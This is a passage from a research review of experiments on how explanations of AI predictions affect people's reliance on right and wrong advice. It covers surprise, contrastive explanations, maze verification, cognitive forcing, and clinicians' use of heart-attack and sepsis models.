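| Childcare, expected | 3.20 | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.64 |
| Childcare, unexpected | 2.66 | 3.61 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Telecommunications, expected | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Telecommunications, unexpected | 3.25 | 3.62 | 2.83 | 3.25 |

People given basic explanations were less willing to act on unexpected predictions than on expected ones. Contrastive explanations removed much of this difference in the childcare task and all of it in the telecommunications task. People who felt they understood a prediction better tended to be more willing to act on it (correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 in the two tasks).

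This is some of the clearest evidence that a well-chosen explanation matters most after a surprise, but it comes from what people said they would do. The contrastive explanations were also about twice as long as the basic ones, and people saw the two together, which may have made the basic ones look incomplete. Maruf and colleagues doubt that length fully explains the preference, because people did not prefer every kind of contrastive explanation. The analysis did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so the explanations may have made people more willing to act on both.

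The least popular kind of explanation was for expected conclusions with surprising reasons, and explained why a feature that seemed important had made no difference. In the telecommunications task, participants preferred it 14 times and the basic explanation 20 times. When the conclusion was unexpected, they preferred the simplest contrastive explanation by 23 to 6. Maruf and colleagues note that in earlier research by Biran and McKeown, people were more satisfied with an explanation of a feature's unexpected effect than with no explanation. People may like having such an explanation but not need it when they already agree with the prediction.

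The system also has to know what the person expected. Maruf and colleagues inferred a plausible expectation from the data, which may differ from what a particular nurse had in mind. If there are only two possible predictions, the system can easily identify the one she expected once it knows that she disagrees. But when there are ten possible diagnoses, an explanation of why the model did not choose pneumonia is little use to someone who expected a blood clot.

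Explaining an unexpected output may take more than knowing which output the person expected instead. In *That's (not) the output I expected!*, Riveiro and Thill (2021) showed 181 people the output of a program that sorted texts into categories, along with either a factual explanation of why the program had chosen a category or a counterfactual explanation of why it had chosen that category instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs. They were right about expected outputs, but neither kind of explanation was adequate for unexpected ones.

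Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what they would want to know. When the output was what they expected, most wanted no explanation. When the output was unexpected, people who chose from a list disagreed about which kind of explanation they wanted, while people who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the program's internal workings led to the output.

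The contrast with Maruf's results may come from what people thought had happened. Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, presents hypotheses in which the program's mistakes are the outputs that call for a counterfactual explanation. Someone who can see that a program has put a text in the wrong category is more likely to wonder how it went wrong than to want reasons to believe the category is right. A mechanistic explanation might tell them how. The childcare directors could not see whether the prediction was wrong, so they had more use for reasons to believe it. Riveiro also suggests that people may want to learn how a system works before they have a use for counterfactuals.

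What people want to know also depends on what they plan to do. In a second experiment by Maruf and colleagues, 89 people imagined that they were patients and chose follow-up questions about their predicted risk of heart disease. They most favoured asking what would have to change for them to get a different prediction, whether their goal was to understand the prediction or to change it. "Why wasn't I given the other prediction?" ranked third for understanding and fourth for changing the prediction. The prediction differed from the participant's guess in only 13% of cases, too few for the researchers to analyse the effect of surprise.

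### Reading and switching after a disagreement

In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues (283 participants), the time people spent on their final answer depended on both the kind of explanation and whether the model agreed with them. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighted data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation.

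People who took longer did not necessarily read the whole explanation. A sample written explanation has more than 250 words, about a minute's reading for most people, but half of all final decisions took less than six seconds. The hidden instruction that 87% of participants missed was in an explanation for the easiest task, so this result is weak evidence of how closely people read after a disagreement.

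When participants disagreed with the model, the format of the explanation strongly affected whether they switched to its prediction. Spillner and colleagues estimated that a written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect. They describe these figures as how many times "as likely" people were to switch, but the figures compare odds, not probabilities. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying their odds by 6.5 gives a switch rate of 81%, about twice as high.

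The estimates are also very uncertain. The odds ratio for written explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. The figure of 6.5 applies to people without experience of AI, and it falls to about 1.8 for those with experience. The researchers collected the data in two rounds, using a different model in each. People in the first round saw highlighting or no explanation, and people in the second saw bar charts or written explanations, so some of the apparent effect of the format may come from differences between the rounds.

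The switch rates are more informative when divided by whether the model was right:

| Explanation and participants | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Inexperienced participants who read written explanations switched about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the model was right, so they showed very little underreliance and a great deal of overreliance. Experienced participants who read the same kind of text could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they rejected right advice about half the time. With bar charts, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Spillner and colleagues did not test these smaller comparisons statistically, so the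 exact ranking of the formats may be unreliable.

The text may have been persuasive because it went beyond the predictive model's reasons and suggested why each feature might matter. The researchers had ChatGPT write it from the same importance values that the charts displayed. In the sample, ChatGPT speculated that the unemployment rate when a student enrolled may have helped them find part-time work. The prediction did depend on the unemployment rate, but the predictive model had no information about whether the student had a job. A reader surprised by the prediction could easily take this speculation as evidence for it.

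### Surprise as a warning sign

Because surprising predictions are sometimes wrong, surprise can protect people from following bad advice. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether explanations strengthen this protection. The researchers asked 218 people to rate how suitable six applicants were for a job in insurance and finance, with the help of an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate, according to ratings by graduate students in organisational psychology. The researchers had lowered the other three by 40%.

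Half of the participants also saw bars showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected each score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one applicant was fluent in English and had above-average grades, but the bars showed both as lowering the score. Anyone who compared the bars with the applicant's CV could have seen that something was wrong.

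Participants found the inaccurate scores more surprising, trusted the algorithm less after seeing them, and departed from them further in their own ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues then estimated how much of this was due to surprise, measured as expectation violation. The inaccurate scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with ratings about 8.5 points further from the score. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, so surprise statistically accounted for less than half of the 12.3 extra points by which people departed from inaccurate scores. It accounted for all of the difference in trust.

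People may have anchored on the algorithm's number even when it surprised them. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a final estimate too close to a number one has already seen. It is one possible reason people sometimes still follow a model after losing trust in it.

The explanations did not make the inaccurate scores more surprising. They increased people's feeling that they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. They also increased overreliance, as people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores even though the evidence of a mistake was on the screen. When the score was accurate, the explanations made little difference and did not reduce underreliance, with participants still departing from the score by about 15 points on average.

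The role of surprise is less certain than the effect of the explanations. Hunsicker and colleagues varied the accuracy of the scores but only measured surprise, using a single question that people answered after rating the applicant. People may have called a score unexpected because they had just departed from it. The researchers had also planned a different analysis and made surprise central only while writing the paper. Every score they designed to be surprising was wrong. Someone who distrusted all surprising scores would therefore have done well in this experiment, but would reject good advice from a model that detects things people miss.

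### Surprising advice that was right

Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues tested the opposite case in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, giving people surprising advice that would have benefited them. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a nightly price for a rental property after learning that similar ones had rented for $110 to $170. A human or AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower price, and students could ask for an explanation before making their final decision.

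Every recommendation was designed to raise the student's expected income, but advice to charge less can look like a loss. Suppose a property has a 60% chance of renting at $150 a night and an 80% chance at $130. The lower price brings in $104 on average, compared with $90, but the $20 reduction is easier to notice than the better chance of finding a guest.

Students were significantly less likely to follow advice to lower their price than advice to raise it, seemingly because lowering it felt like a loss. Disagreement alone does not explain the difference, since both kinds of advice contradicted their first choice. The effect was weaker when the adviser was an AI, which the researchers attribute to people seeing AI as more competent at tasks that involve data.

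The students could ask for an explanation whenever they wanted, but only about half did, and they asked an AI less often than a human. Many of those who asked still kept their own price, and Jenkin and colleagues found that seeking an explanation had little effect on whether students followed the advice. This is a problem for the idea that people reject surprising advice because it hasn't been explained.

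People chose whether to see an explanation, as in some of the studies of expert systems, so the experiment doesn't give a clean estimate of the effect of explanations. Those who asked for one may have been the most doubtful about the advice, which would hide a real benefit.

### Accepting a surprise without an explanation

People sometimes accept surprising advice even when they have no explanation for it. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) ran three experiments in which people working on a reasoning task received an unexpected suggestion from an AI that gave no reasons. If their own approach had just failed unexpectedly, that failure made participants more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, and also more likely to put effort into explaining it.

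When participants described their thoughts aloud, some had stopped working on the original problem. They put their effort into finding reasons to justify the AI's answer rather than checking whether it was right, and they ignored other clues. This resembles the explanation effect that worried researchers in auditing, except that these participants produced explanations without being asked. A nurse who has just misjudged one patient might likewise respond to the next warning by searching the history for anything that supports it.

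People who come up with their own reasons for a prediction may feel strongly that they understand it, even though those reasons may have nothing to do with what the model computed. In the third experiment, di Prisco and Dello Russo found evidence that these reactions can make people perform worse when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

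## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice (2019 to 2025)

For decades, researchers mostly asked whether explanations make people more willing to accept a model's advice. By about 2019 they were increasingly asking whether explanations do this only when the advice is right. An explanation can make people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. Whether this makes their decisions worse depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with them.

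Suppose a nurse and a model disagree about 100 patients, and there are only two possible answers for each, so either the nurse or the model is right every time. The nurse switches to the model's answer 40% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with them. Both rates are the same whether the model is right or wrong.

| Disagreements in which the model is right | Switch rate | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Net change in correct decisions |
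|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| 60 | 60% | 36 | 24 | +12 |
| 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 36 | −12 |

With the better model, explanations raise the net gain from 8 correct decisions to 12, although the nurse is no better at telling good advice from bad. With the worse model, the same explanations raise the net loss from 8 to 12. If explanations instead raised switching to 60% when the advice was right and left it at 40% when it was wrong, the nurse would gain 20 correct decisions with the better model and break even with the worse one.

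Suppose the model is right in a share *p* of disagreements, and people switch to its answer at rate *r* when it is right and rate *w* when it is wrong. The net gain per disagreement is then *pr* − (1 − *p*)*w*. When *r* and *w* are equal, more switching helps if *p* is above one half and hurts if it is below.

Many early experiments in which explanations improved people's accuracy used a model much more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected several of these in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their accuracy was 51.1% working alone and 74.6% with the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI's own accuracy was 87.0%. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would have raised their accuracy. People and AI together did not do better than the AI alone in any of the collected studies.

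### Reviews and exam questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance. They therefore chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate. One of the researchers, Marco Ribeiro, had helped develop LIME.

The participants were 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the exam. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

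Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For exam questions, it was a short written argument.

In the main experiment, people working alone were 82% accurate on the beer reviews. They were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw LIME's explanation of the recommended answer. No explanation did significantly better than confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Explanations of the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but they lowered it on beer reviews and exam questions when the AI was wrong.

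The confidence score was hard for explanations to improve on, because seven of the eight reviews that the AI got wrong in each set were in the half where it was less confident. People who copied the AI when it was confident and read carefully when it was not would have copied only one error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations would help people who see no confidence score. The results for wrong advice also rest on only eight reviews in each set and seven exam questions, although about 100 people saw each version.

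Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews people found easy. If so, people rejected the wrong advice because they already knew the answer, and the explanation may have contributed little. Participants also learned the correct answer after each review, and one reported stopping taking the AI's advice after two bad recommendations.

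The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were no more accurate overall, presumably because they rejected some correct recommendations along with the wrong ones.

At the time of these experiments, a good language model was only as accurate as a crowd worker on law school questions. Current models do far better, so people who copied their answers would now score well. But their higher accuracy also makes their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

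### Apartments with too many bathrooms

LIME only approximates a model, so poor fidelity could explain these results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

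Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same price. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what the model would do, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, but they followed it no more closely. This fits poorly with the long-held view, especially since following the model more would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people's final estimates were less accurate than the model's.

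The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed where the error came from. The researchers then divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and found the same result with 750 new participants.

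Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and it no longer mattered whether they could see the formula. The formula also made no difference in an experiment where people estimated every price before they learned there was a model.

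The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price, and each participant saw only one or two such cases. But the pattern appeared in three experiments and disappeared when people had a reason to look at the apartment first. This suggests that even a perfectly faithful explanation can increase overreliance if it distracts people from the case.

### Explanations with no content

People may respond to the presence of an explanation even if they don't use its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues took this idea from an experiment at a library photocopier in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). When a stranger asked to go first to copy a few pages, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger added the empty reason that they had to make copies, 93% agreed, about as many as when the stranger said they were in a rush (94%).

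Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother using a diet app. The mother wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones that described how the app used her details to calculate calories. The other ten saw empty explanations. For example, the app asked for her age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

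| Explanation | Chose the salad | Agreed that they understood how the app processed the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

An explanation that revealed almost nothing gave people a feeling of understanding, and some of them acted on the advice. But the groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between none and four about 9% of the time. One of the empty explanations also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose salad said they wanted the best result. The real explanations included the app's certainty, which people in that group gave as their reason. So people may have responded to a promise and a confidence figure more than to the word "because".

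The recommendation of salad was also neither right nor wrong, so this experiment tested whether people accept advice, not whether they can reject wrong advice. It also shows that if researchers compare a real explanation only with no explanation, they can't tell whether its content made the difference.

A bad explanation doesn't always make people more likely to accept an AI's advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a bogus explanation, which was plausible but didn't accurately reflect how the AI reached its answer, than when it came with none. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, which people tend to have about songs.

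Real explanations can also increase underreliance on an algorithm. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. After they made their own estimate, an algorithm recommended an order. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm did. People who received no explanation followed it 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for those who received the fullest explanation. The researchers think that seeing how the algorithm worked made people believe they could calculate a better order themselves.

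### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a theory to explain these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their view, knowing how the AI reached the answer is not enough, and an explanation's fidelity to the model is largely irrelevant for a single decision.

In the main example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

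People who can check an AI's answers can benefit from it even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the right answers and works out the rest, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. In the earlier formula, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0.

Small changes to the maze can make the same explanation much less useful. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the person knows the route fails but not whether another one exists. If the person has to find the nearest of three exits, a route to one exit helps very little, because they would need to see the shortest route to each.

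The same applies to highlighted text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to answer the question. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the rest may be scathing.

Most predictions in this field are more like the film review, because they are about the future and nothing on the screen can confirm them. A nurse may learn from a list of old diagnoses why a model predicted a heart attack, but the list does not show that the patient will have one.

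Fok and Weld also think that this uncertainty makes the usual definition of appropriate reliance unfair. Two loan applicants may be identical on paper and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other does not. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the prediction both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. They would rather judge whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or the officer's own judgment. This standard is harder to apply because researchers have to estimate those chances.

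### Highlighted and written routes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the maze task in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

They theorized that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will often do neither. They varied the effort by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares.

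Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which are slow to solve. It made no clear difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers expected, or in the medium ones, where they had predicted a benefit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information, but people had to trace the route themselves. These directions did not reduce overreliance at any maze size.

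People also accepted wrong advice less often when each correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent, which suggests that they have some control over whether they follow a machine. Experiments with poorly paid crowd workers may therefore overstate how often professionals would accept wrong advice, though professionals are often short of time, which could make them accept it more often.

In the most obvious version, the route turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, each with very few wrong routes, so the true figure may be higher. More importantly, a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could reject the route without showing it to a person. Explanations of this kind are most useful when a person can check something that the program cannot.

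### Cases that fit the theory badly

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people and AI together outperformed either alone.

| Could people verify the answer? | Outperformed both | Outperformed both, but also did so without explanations | Did not outperform both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The split is perfect, which is a reason for some caution. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. One of the five successes, Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment on quiz questions, is also disputable. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies without complementary performance because the AI outperformed top players.

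Complementary performance is also a high standard, because an explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong without making them more accurate than the AI. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words increased switching to right advice more than switching to wrong advice. The highlights seem to have helped a little, even though a few highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake.

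Some explanations did not help even though people could check them. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, people could have spotted inaccurate scores for job applicants by comparing the explanations with the CVs, but the explanations increased overreliance. People could also check the written maze routes, but did not benefit from them.

Fok and Weld can answer that verification is a matter of degree, and that it has to be easy enough for people to bother. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because if an explanation fails, someone can say that checking it was too much work. To test the theory properly, researchers need to measure or vary the effort of checking before they see the results, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

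### Making people think first

If people don't check a model's advice because checking takes effort, one remedy is to make the check harder to skip. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) took this idea from medicine, where "cognitive forcing" measures such as checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to interrupt hasty diagnoses.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to add, with estimates of the change in carbohydrates and flavour. Its choice of ingredient to remove was correct 75% of the time.

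Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. These are the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

| | Followed the AI on what to remove | Removed the right ingredient | Made the best full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 3% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 9% |
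| No AI | – | 49% | 18% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance on the first choice. Overreliance on the full replacement fell from 30% to 26%, but this difference could be due to chance. People who had no AI still did best on these meals, and cognitive forcing undid less than half of the harm from using the AI.

Cognitive forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the meals, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that cognitive forcing reduced accuracy on those meals from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more wrong advice and more right advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. A hospital might accept a few more missed warnings to avoid unnecessary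 surgery, or the reverse.

People rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do on the meals where the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users said they preferred might therefore choose the one that led to more overreliance.

The three methods did not differ detectably, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first is better than waiting. It shows that timing matters, but because every version with cognitive forcing included the explanation, it does not show whether the explanation contributed anything once people had stopped to think.

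Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among people who scored high, cognitive forcing raised the share of best replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among those who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance.

Later evidence that need for cognition (a liking for mental effort) matters is weak. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that it would affect how much explanations helped in the largest mazes, but it did not. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested it with 288 people who decided whether to approve loans. Among those who saw explanations, people with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate and found the task about equally difficult.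 Despite its title, the study did not measure mental ability, so it doesn't show whether more able people use explanations better.

### Explanations that match how people reason

Another remedy is to choose explanations that people can compare with what they already know. The best-known evidence comes from Wang and Yin, who compared four kinds of explanation for predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin's 2022 study found that showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction did best when people knew something about the subject. For both simple and complex models, it could improve people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty, and how well their trust matched its accuracy.

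So feature importance can help people tell right advice from wrong, at least when they have some knowledge to compare it with, as most people do about why a person might reoffend. Fok and Weld's collection includes results by Wang and Yin on reoffending and on types of forest cover. In neither task did people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The two findings are compatible because people's trust can follow a model's accuracy more closely while their decisions remain less accurate than the model's.

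People may also find it natural to compare a case with similar past cases. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which participants predicted people's incomes. When the AI was right, participants were more accurate with similar cases than with no AI, while feature importance tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong. Because the comparison for similar cases was with no help at all, some of the benefit may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the cases.

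An explanation that fits people's reasoning can also be more persuasive when it is wrong. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 53% of the people who judged beer reviews found the explanations chosen by a researcher useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but the explanations people preferred did not make them more accurate.

In the loan experiment, Cau and Spano compared feature importance, similar cases, rules and counterfactuals (altered versions of an application that would have led the AI to the opposite decision). They had expected feature importance to produce the most accurate decisions, but it did not differ significantly from the other conditions by the strict standard they had set in advance.

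Counterfactuals were more promising. In an analysis that Cau and Spano had not planned, counterfactuals widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. This result needs repeating, because each participant judged only five loans where the AI was right and three where it was wrong, and the researchers ran many such comparisons. If it holds, counterfactuals did the most to help participants judge the advice, even though participants found them harder to understand than feature importance.

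## Clinicians' ratings of explanations and their decisions (2021 to 2025)

Many of the experiments on wrong advice used crowd workers, but other researchers have tested nurses and doctors, often recording both their decisions and their opinions of the explanations. Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, an explanation led healthcare workers to act on a warning they otherwise mostly ignored, although few liked the explanation. In the other, doctors followed advice about equally often whether or not it came with an explanation.

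### A heart attack warning and a drug dose

In the heart attack study, Panigutti and colleagues analysed answers from 28 healthcare workers: 20 nurses, five doctors and three others. Each estimated the risk for two similar patients, seeing only the model's warning for one and a warning with an explanation for the other. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had counted towards the warning. It also listed diagnoses the patient had never had that would have changed the prediction, and summarised both in writing.

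Without an explanation, the median weight of advice (the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice that they close) was 0, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate. With an explanation, the median was 0.31. Participants' stated trust in the system and confidence in their estimates did not change detectably. When they saw only the warning, 54% asked for an explanation in their comments, but most of them were dissatisfied with the one they received. One doctor wrote that the explanation made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

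The model was right about both patients, so any move towards the warning improved the estimate. The experiment can't show whether the same explanation would have made people accept a false alarm. Panigutti and colleagues raise this possibility because people moved their estimates towards the advice after reading an explanation they thought was poor.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive care doctors. The doctors prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The recommended doses came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of about 17,000 patients. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four of them for practice. In some cases doctors saw only the patient's data, and in others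 they also saw one of three kinds of extra information:

| Extra information | Average difference in fluid dose | Average difference in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given similar patients | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| The model's recommended doses | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| The model's recommended doses with an explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

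The differences are measured against the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data for the same patient. The researchers counted differences in either direction, so ordinary disagreement among doctors would produce a figure above zero even if the extra information had no effect. Chance could explain the 70 ml figure for other doctors' doses, but probably not the figures for the model's advice. The explanation, a list of the five most important measurements, had no detectable effect beyond that of the advice.

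Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

This was a fairly weak test of whether ratings predict behaviour. Each doctor gave a single rating for all the explanations, and most ratings were low. The researchers also measured adherence as the distance between the doctor's dose and the model's, so doctors who would have prescribed that dose anyway counted as adherent.

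### What could reconcile the two results

Nurses and intensive care doctors may need explanations for different purposes. One nurse in the heart attack study wrote that doctors in her department were keen to send patients home, and that such a tool could help nurses "justify their reasons for keeping a patient in hospital". A nurse in that position needs reasons that will persuade a doctor, whereas the intensive care doctors were making the decision themselves. This is only one comment, and the study had too few doctors to compare the professions properly.

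Familiarity with the task probably matters too. Panigutti and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with estimating heart attack risk gave the unexplained warning less weight (a correlation of −0.58), but they did not find this relationship when the warning came with an explanation. The explanation may have persuaded the more experienced people to consider a warning they otherwise discounted, but 28 participants are too few to be sure.

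An experiment on X-rays fits the simpler account that explanations help people who know less about the task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnoses that were always correct, as in the heart attack study. Some diagnoses came with marks on the image showing where to look. Physicians who were not experts in reading X-rays benefited considerably from advice with these marks when they believed it came from an AI.

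Nagendran and colleagues found almost no relationship between doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed the model, but all the doctors worked in intensive care and knew the task. Seniority made more difference in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026). When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer in 65.8% of cases and senior residents in 84.0%. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 42.3% of the time.

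Advice also varies in how useful it is without an explanation. The heart attack model gave only a yes, so nurses had to guess how high the risk was. The AI Clinician gave an exact dose, which a doctor could adopt or adjust immediately. This may be why the unexplained dose had a clear effect while the unexplained warning had so little.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that there may have been a ceiling effect, because the doctors who were willing to follow the model had already done so before they saw any reasons. Doctors probably had room to move further towards the model's advice, so any ceiling was on how far they were willing to go. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on the same task, in which doctors' final fluid doses were still an average of 171 ml per hour away from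 safe advice.

The experiments also differ in size, with 56 estimates behind the heart attack result and 1,032 prescriptions behind the sepsis result. Small experiments that find a clear effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true effect of the heart attack explanation may be smaller than the medians indicate. However, Panigutti and colleagues asked for estimates before and after the advice, which makes a change of mind easier to detect.

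The content of the explanation also seems to matter. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery. They saw advice with no explanation, with SHAP (a widely used method of calculating feature importance), or with a clinical explanation, and they accepted it most readily with the clinical explanation. The doctors in the sepsis experiment saw only a list of measurements, so that experiment does not show that doctors would ignore a better explanation.

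### Taking part of the advice

The sepsis experiment recorded what doctors prescribed but not why. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients on a screen. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and chose cases in which it disagreed with common practice. Clinicians could start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

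The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. They then saw the AI's recommendation as text for the second patient, with a chart of feature importance for the third, and with a chart comparing five possible treatments for the fourth. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature importance chart than with text alone. But they chose exactly what the AI recommended about 42% of the time with all three versions, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation.

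The charts always came after the plain text, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system. Each version also had only 24 decisions, too few to rule out a moderate effect on agreement.

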